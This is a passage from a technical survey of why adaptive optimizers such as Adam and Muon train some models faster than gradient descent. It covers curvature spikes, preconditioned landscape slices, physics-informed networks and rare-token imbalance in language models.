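They used this method on language models of 640 million, 1 billion and 3 billion parameters, with 8, 16 and 32 layers, trained with AdamW. The smallest model trained smoothly. In the two larger ones, the raw and preconditioned sharpness spiked while the learning rate was still rising, and training diverged. The peak learning rate was 0.008, twenty times the 0.0004 they describe as common for such models, so these runs show more about how training fails under stress than about how it normally behaves.

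The spikes in curvature coincided with spikes in the loss, but this does not show which caused which. An intervention by Ramasinghe and colleagues gives somewhat better evidence. They kept half of the layers inactive until the learning rate had peaked, which held the curvature down. On one dataset, the 1-billion-parameter model then trained stably at the high learning rate, where the unmodified version diverged. But keeping layers inactive also makes the network shallower early in training, so lower curvature may not be the only reason it trained stably.

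### Redrawing the surface in the optimizer's coordinates

A slice can account for the rescaling if the author changes its coordinates. In the valley with divisors of 10 and 1, replacing x with x′ = √10 · x and leaving y unchanged turns the loss into ½(10x′² + y²). The adaptive update is then an ordinary gradient step on this rounder surface, with the same learning rate η.

For a real network, the plotting direction d becomes D^(−1/2)d, which divides each entry by the square root of that weight's divisor. The slice then shows a preconditioned curvature. Cohen, Damian and colleagues use the same rescaling for a measurement, not a landscape plot, when they compare RMSProp's oscillations with their predictions.

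The choice of direction still matters. A random slice would show roughly the average preconditioned curvature, just as an ordinary random slice shows the average raw curvature. A slice along the top eigenvector of the preconditioned Hessian would show the direction most likely to become unstable. For Adam, the plot could include a parabola with curvature 38/η. If the loss curved more strongly than the parabola, a frozen Adam would diverge in that direction. However, Fong and Yang's runs show that real Adam can keep training there if little of the gradient points that way.

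A redrawn slice describes only one moment of one run, because the divisors keep changing. Two optimizers with different divisors also need different coordinates, so the widths of their valleys are not comparable even when the slices pass through the same weights. The reader can still compare how far each curve is from its own optimizer's limit.

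## Do the plots explain why adaptive methods train some models faster?

The stability limit caps the length of an optimizer's steps, but how fast the loss falls also depends on their direction. Adam is much faster than plain gradient descent on some models and about as fast on others. Gradient descent does especially badly on some networks trained to satisfy physical equations and on language models trained with large batches.

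### Networks trained on physical equations

A physics-informed neural network represents a physical quantity, such as the temperature along a rod, as a function of position. Its loss measures how far the output is from satisfying the governing equation, so training can do without measured data. In *Visualizing the loss landscapes of physics-informed neural networks*, Rowan and Murphy-Blanchard apply many of the plotting methods from earlier sections to two such problems. The simpler one is

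u″ + f = 0, with u(0) = u(1) = 0

where u is the unknown quantity and f is a known source. They trained on two different losses:

strong form: ½∫(u″ + f)² dx

energy: ∫(½u′² − fu) dx

The same u minimises both, so any difference in training comes from the shape of the two surfaces and not from the solution.

Around the trained weights, nine random planes for each loss looked smooth, convex and well-conditioned, meaning curved about equally in every direction. The paper argues that this challenges the usual view of such losses as noisy and ill-conditioned. But random planes are poor evidence about conditioning, because they average over the Hessian's eigenvalues. Suppose a network with 480 weights, the size used here, has ten directions of curvature 100 and 470 of curvature zero. The strongest and weakest curvatures within a random plane would typically differ by only a factor of two or three.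 The paper's own eigenvalue plots are closer to this example than to equal curvature in every direction, since nearly all the eigenvalues were close to zero while the largest grew throughout training.

Rowan and Murphy-Blanchard then compared Adam with full-batch gradient descent without momentum. On the simple problem, neither got stuck in ten runs per setting, even with only five neurons per layer. The second problem was the twisting of a rubber-like disk, with five runs per setting. Gradient descent on the energy loss stalled before reaching the solution, with both a large and a small network, and Adam did better. On the strong-form loss, gradient descent did not stall. Rowan and Murphy-Blanchard say it is not yet clear which differences between the two landscapes explain this.

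If anything, the plots for the disk make the strong-form loss look harder to optimize, yet gradient descent succeeded on it. Along the straight line from start to finish, the energy loss fell steadily in all ten runs, and the strong-form loss fell steadily in all but two, one with a flat stretch and one with a small barrier.

On the simple problem, another plot did distinguish the energy loss from the strong-form loss. When Rowan and Murphy-Blanchard evaluated each grid point at freshly drawn positions x, the energy surface looked like pure noise, while the strong-form surface kept its bowl shape. At the solution, the strong-form error is zero at every x, but the energy integrand varies with x. The variance was five orders of magnitude larger for the energy loss. This difference matters for training on random positions, but it cannot explain the stalled runs, which used a fixed set of points.

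The learning rate may have contributed to the stall. The disk runs used 0.0005 for both optimizers and both losses, and on the simple problem the energy gradients were much smaller than the strong-form gradients. With a steady gradient of 0.001, 5,000 steps of gradient descent at that rate would move a weight by 0.0025, while Adam would move it by about 2.5. A loss curve looks the same whether the optimizer is moving slowly down a gentle slope or is trapped in a minimum. Measuring the gradient at the stalled weights, or continuing with a higher learning rate, would distinguish the two cases.

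Other plots of physics-informed losses look different. *Neuroevolution of Physics-Informed Neural Nets* (2022) trained one network on a convection–diffusion equation and another on data, then plotted both losses along their top two Hessian directions. The physics-informed surface was much more rugged. *Taming the Loss Landscape of PINNs with Noisy Feynman-Kac Supervision* (2026) plotted a jagged surface for an equation describing how long a randomly moving particle takes to escape a region, and attributed the network's failure to this jaggedness. A variant with extra supervision had a smooth surface with a single minimum.

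These papers use different equations, planes and treatments of boundary conditions, so their plots do not contradict each other. They do show that physics-informed losses are neither always smooth nor always jagged. The Feynman–Kac comparison also changes the loss function, so the slices cannot show whether jaggedness caused the failure.

### Ill-conditioning, and Adam followed by L-BFGS

Rathore, Lei and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in Training PINNs*, measured the spread of curvatures instead of plotting slices. They trained networks with three hidden layers on convection, reaction and wave equations, and estimated the distribution of the Hessian's eigenvalues at the end of training. The largest eigenvalue exceeded 1,000 for the reaction equation, 10,000 for convection and 100,000 for the wave equation, while a large share were near zero.

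Most of the ill-conditioning came from the part of the loss that contains the differential equation, because differentiation amplifies rapid wiggles. The second derivative of sin(x) is −sin(x), while the second derivative of sin(10x) is −100·sin(10x). An error shaped like sin(10x) therefore adds about 10,000 times as much to a squared second-derivative loss as an equally large error shaped like sin(x). The optimizer has to keep its steps short enough not to overshoot on the wiggly errors, so the smooth ones shrink slowly. For linear equations, Rathore and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the ill-conditioning gets worse as the number of training points grows.

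Near-zero eigenvalues alone would not prove that training is slow, because flat directions slow training only if moving along them can still reduce the loss. Starting from the trained weights, Rowan and Murphy-Blanchard took 500 steps along the flattest direction they could find. The weights moved by 20 units, about 2.5 times the length of the weight vector, and the loss changed by less than a billionth. Some flat directions exist because the network has learned redundant building blocks, and moving along them does not reduce the loss.

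Rathore and colleagues tested this by training with different optimizers, including the curvature-based method L-BFGS and their own Newton-type method, NNCG. They tuned Adam's learning rate and gave the first three methods 41,000 steps. The table shows the best relative error against the true solution.

| Method | Convection | Reaction | Wave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 6.0% | 2.1% | 34.9% |
| L-BFGS | 0.8% | 3.8% | 33.5% |
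| Adam, then L-BFGS | 0.4% | 1.9% | 5.5% |
| Adam, then L-BFGS, then gradient descent | 0.4% | 1.9% | 5.5% |
| Adam, then L-BFGS, then NNCG | 0.2% | 1.0% | 1.3% |

L-BFGS's preconditioner reduced the largest eigenvalue by a factor of at least 1,000. Switching from Adam to L-BFGS helped least on the reaction equation, which was the least ill-conditioned. Rathore and colleagues suggest that L-BFGS does worse alone because it tends to move toward saddle points, which Adam avoids early in training, but they do not test this directly.

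The last two rows matter for the stalled disk runs. L-BFGS often stopped because it could not find an acceptable step length, although the gradient was still well above zero. Gradient descent then made no progress, which could easily be mistaken for reaching a minimum, but NNCG cut the loss more than tenfold from the same weights.

The experiments explain why Adam is slow on these losses and what speeds it up, but not why gradient descent is even slower, because no run used gradient descent from the beginning.

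### Rare tokens in language models

Zipf's law is a common approximation of token frequencies, in which the kth most frequent token has a frequency proportional to 1/k. In a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens that follows this law, the top token makes up about 9% of the text. Each token ranked below 1,000th makes up less than 0.01%, but together they account for about a third.

In *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models*, Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues (2024) trained a small GPT-2 on Wikipedia text with SGD and Adam, using 512 sequences of 1,024 tokens per step. They sorted the tokens by frequency, divided them into ten groups that each covered about 10% of the data, and plotted a loss curve for each group. Adam reduced the loss on all ten, but SGD made little or no progress on the rare groups. After 15,000 steps, SGD's loss on the rarest group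 was higher than at the start.

Their simplest model of the cause gives each token k one weight, which starts at 1 and should be 0:

L = Σ πₖ · ½wₖ²

where πₖ is the token's frequency. The gradient for wₖ is πₖwₖ, so each step of gradient descent multiplies wₖ by (1 − ηπₖ). A learning rate of 1/π₁ fits the most frequent token in one step and cannot go much higher without making that token unstable. At this rate, the weight of the token ranked 1,000 shrinks by a thousandth per step and takes about 690 steps to halve. For the 50,000-token vocabulary above, 43% of the loss would remain after 100 steps, 24% after 1,000 and 6% after 10,000. An optimizer that steps by the sign of the gradient, as Adam approximately does, moves every weight at the same speed.

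### Why the average loss hides the cause

A slice or a loss curve plots L, which is an average over tokens. In the model above, the curvature along wₖ is πₖ, so a slice along the weight of the token ranked 1,000 is a thousand times flatter than one along the top token's. Moving that weight all the way to its best value lowers L by only about 0.00004, from a starting value of 0.5. The 49,000 rare tokens together account for a third of the initial loss, but a slice along any one of their weights would look flat, and a reader would conclude that moving that weight could not reduce the loss.

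The average also doesn't show how the loss is distributed across tokens. A model with a loss of 4 on every token has the same height on the plot as one with a loss of 1 on the more common half of the tokens and 7 on the rarer half. Computing each point on a slice already requires the loss on every token, so averaging within ten frequency groups would give ten surfaces with little extra computation.

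Even split curves would not establish the cause, since rare tokens might simply be harder to predict. Kunstner and colleagues therefore changed the data and the training:

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Add 10,240 rare classes, five images each, to MNIST by marking copied images with barcodes | Gradient descent made almost no progress on the rare half of the data; Adam did |
| Train on the barcoded images alone, so that all classes are equally common | Both optimizers reached negligible error within 200 steps |
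| Give ImageNet classes frequencies proportional to 1/k | SGD fell behind Adam on ResNet-18, although the two were level on a uniform subset |
| Train a linear classifier on random inputs with imbalanced labels | Gradient descent was again slow on rare classes |
| Make the inputs of such a classifier nearly perpendicular to each other | Gradient descent no longer lagged on rare classes |
| Weight each class's loss by 1/√πₖ | SGD improved on all four problems tested |

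The barcode control is the most useful row because it shows that gradient descent can learn those images when the classes are balanced. The row on perpendicular inputs shows that imbalance alone is not enough to produce the gap between gradient descent and Adam. Kunstner and colleagues also separated step length from direction. Normalising gradient descent's step length helped somewhat, but copying Adam's direction by using the signs of the gradient closed most of the gap.

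Kunstner and colleagues' analysis of linear classifiers helps explain why dividing by the size of the gradient works. Once the model gives the right class a probability of p, the gradient for class k's weights is roughly proportional to (1 − p)πₖ and the curvature to p(1 − p)πₖ, where πₖ is the class's frequency. Because both scale with frequency, dividing by the size of the gradient roughly divides by the curvature too. This holds only where training has made progress. At the starting weights, the curvature was the same for every class, and when they reversed the sign of all the weights along Adam's path, the relation between gradient and curvature reversed as well.

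In a simplified case where every example of a class is identical and the classes do not overlap, they prove that class k's loss under gradient descent with tiny steps falls in proportion to 1/(πₖt), where πₖ is the class's frequency and t is the training time. Under sign descent, the loss falls exponentially, at a rate that does not depend on πₖ. They note that this setting favours sign descent because the inputs lie along the axes.

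### How much imbalance explains

*Is your batch size the problem?* (2025) limits the claim. It notes that token frequencies are equally uneven at every batch size, yet SGD performs well with small batches. With large batches, SGD trailed Adam on common tokens as well as rare ones. Kunstner and colleagues used about half a million tokens per step, so their language-model result comes from the large-batch setting, where SGD performs worst.

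*Beyond a Single Explanation of the Adam–SGD Gap* found that the gap persisted across different vocabulary sizes and distributions. It also appeared in a regression task, which has no classes, where the best SGD run's final loss was about 20% higher than Adam's. In a setup where earlier work had linked imbalance to a clear advantage for Adam, tuned SGD was about 3% behind. According to *Provable Benefit of SignGD* (2025), another proposed cause is that SGD cannot sustain large effective learning rates.

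Kunstner and colleagues had already said that imbalance was not the only cause. Their experiments show that imbalance can create a gap where there was none, but not that it accounts for the whole gap in language models.

### What one step gains and what it costs

Imbalance is a property of the data, so a full explanation also needs a link from the data to the loss that each step removes. The one-step formula from the first section, a gain from going downhill minus a penalty for curvature, provides one. The penalty splits into the squared length of the step and the curvature along it:

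decrease in loss ≈ ⟨G, Z⟩ − ½‖Z‖² · S, where S = ⟨Z, H[Z]⟩ / ‖Z‖²

Here ‖Z‖ is the length of the update Z, and S is the curvature along it, which Wang and colleagues call the normalized directional sharpness.

On the loss 50x² + ½y², gradient descent's first step from (1, 1) runs almost exactly along the steep axis, where the curvature S is about 100. Adam's first step runs along the diagonal, where S is 50.5. Per unit of length, the loss initially falls more slowly in Adam's direction, at a rate of 71 compared with 100, but the curvature is about half as large. With the best possible step length, gradient descent reduces the loss from 50.5 to 0.5, while Adam reduces it to zero.

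*Why Muon Outperforms Adam* measures both terms in a real model. Wang and colleagues trained a 124-million-parameter language model on web text with Adam and with Muon, choosing each learning rate by grid search. The Muon run still used Adam for the embeddings and the output layer. Muon reached a given loss sooner, so they compared the runs at equal validation loss as well as at equal steps.

For Adam, the formula closely predicted how much each step lowered the loss on its batch. For Muon, the loss fell slightly more than predicted. The two optimizers had similar first-order gains and step lengths, but at equal loss the curvature along Adam's steps was on average 1.76 times that along Muon's. At the same step count the ratio was 2.94, which overstates the difference because Muon was further along in training. Within this approximation, Muon's advantage per step comes almost entirely from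 the direction of its steps.

### Why measure along the step?

To second order, the only curvature that affects a step's loss is the curvature along that step. The two-variable plots, random slices and top eigenvectors in earlier sections all use directions the optimizer did not choose. In the 3D-object classifiers discussed earlier, Muon's solutions had top eigenvalues 5 to 22 times as large as Adam's. That is compatible with lower curvature along Muon's steps, because a high-curvature direction does not raise the loss if the steps avoid it. Measuring the curvature along a step takes only one product of the Hessian with a vector, and Wang and colleagues did this every 500 steps.

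It also avoids part of the weight-scale problem. In the two-weight network with loss ½(w₁w₂ − 1)², a step of (0.1, 0.1) from (1, 1) has a penalty of 0.02. At (10, 0.1), which computes the same function, the matching step is (1, 0.01), with the same penalty. But the split between step length and curvature still changes with weight scale. S is 2 at the first point and 0.04 at the second, so the finding that Muon's advantage lies in S and not in step length depends on how the weights are scaled.

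Each optimizer's curvature comes from its own run, so the ratio of 1.76 could arise because Muon chooses flatter directions at a given point, because it reached a flatter region, or both. Computing both optimizers' updates at the same saved weights would separate these effects.

Wang and colleagues support the first reading with a simplified quadratic loss. Suppose a tenth of the directions have curvature 100 and the rest have curvature 1, and the gradient is three times as large along each steep direction. Gradient descent puts half of its squared step into the steep directions, so S is 50.5. If Muon's singular directions line up with these curvature directions, Muon spreads its step evenly across all directions and S is 10.9. In simulations of a similar model, S was 9% of its gradient descent value for Muon and 50% for Adam.

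However, Adam lowered the loss only 1.22 times as much as gradient descent in those simulations, so the model does not reproduce Adam's large lead over gradient descent on language models. One likely reason is that the simulations orient the curvature at random, which removes its alignment with the axes that helps Adam in transformers.

### Explanations that needed an intervention

Researchers drew the most landscape plots for the case where gradient descent stalls on the disk, and that case is still unexplained. The better-supported explanations began with other measurements: eigenvalue spectra for the physical equations, loss curves split by token frequency for language models, and the two terms of the expansion for Muon. Each measurement suggested a cause, and testing that cause required an experiment that changed something.

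For Muon, Wang and colleagues generated text from an artificial grammar with 4,411 tokens, varied how uneven the token frequencies were, and trained a 9-million-parameter model on each version. The table gives the average curvature along the optimizer's steps, relative to the value for Muon on the least uneven text.

| Imbalance level | Adam | Muon | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.63 | 1.00 | 0.63 |
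| 1 | 2.38 | 1.25 | 1.13 |

More imbalance raised the curvature for both optimizers, but much more for Adam. This connects the rare-token explanation to the one-step explanation. However, the curvature along Adam's steps was higher even at level 0, so imbalance does not fully explain the difference.

In a related paper, *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) changed the optimizer one part at a time. They trained a 160-million-parameter language model for 10,000 steps, using Muon for some weight matrices and Adam for the rest. In an attention layer, the queries and keys match tokens, and the value and output matrices determine what information passes between the matched tokens.

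| Matrices trained with Muon | Validation loss |
|---|---|
| None (Adam throughout) | 3.924 |
| Query and key | 3.893 |
| Value and output | 3.764 |
| Value, output and feed-forward | 3.586 |
| All | 3.565 |

Using Muon on the value, output and feed-forward matrices recovered 94% of the improvement. Using it on the query and key matrices recovered only 9%, although those two have as many weights as the value and output matrices.

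The paper's explanation is that the matrices that benefit store associations, such as that between a country and its capital, and that Muon learns rare associations as fast as common ones. The first section's matrix with singular values of 4 and 2 shows how this could work. If those values stand for a common and a rare association, Adam's first step updates only the common one, while Muon's updates both equally. In a separate test on data with uneven class frequencies, both optimizers learned the common classes well, but Muon did better on the rare ones.

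The swaps do not test the curvature explanation, because they compare only the final loss. In the 124-million-parameter model, about 70% of the difference in within-layer curvature between Adam and Muon came from the first and last of its 12 layers. Measuring the curvature along the steps of the mixed runs would show whether Muon's speed comes from the same matrices where the curvature along its steps is lower.
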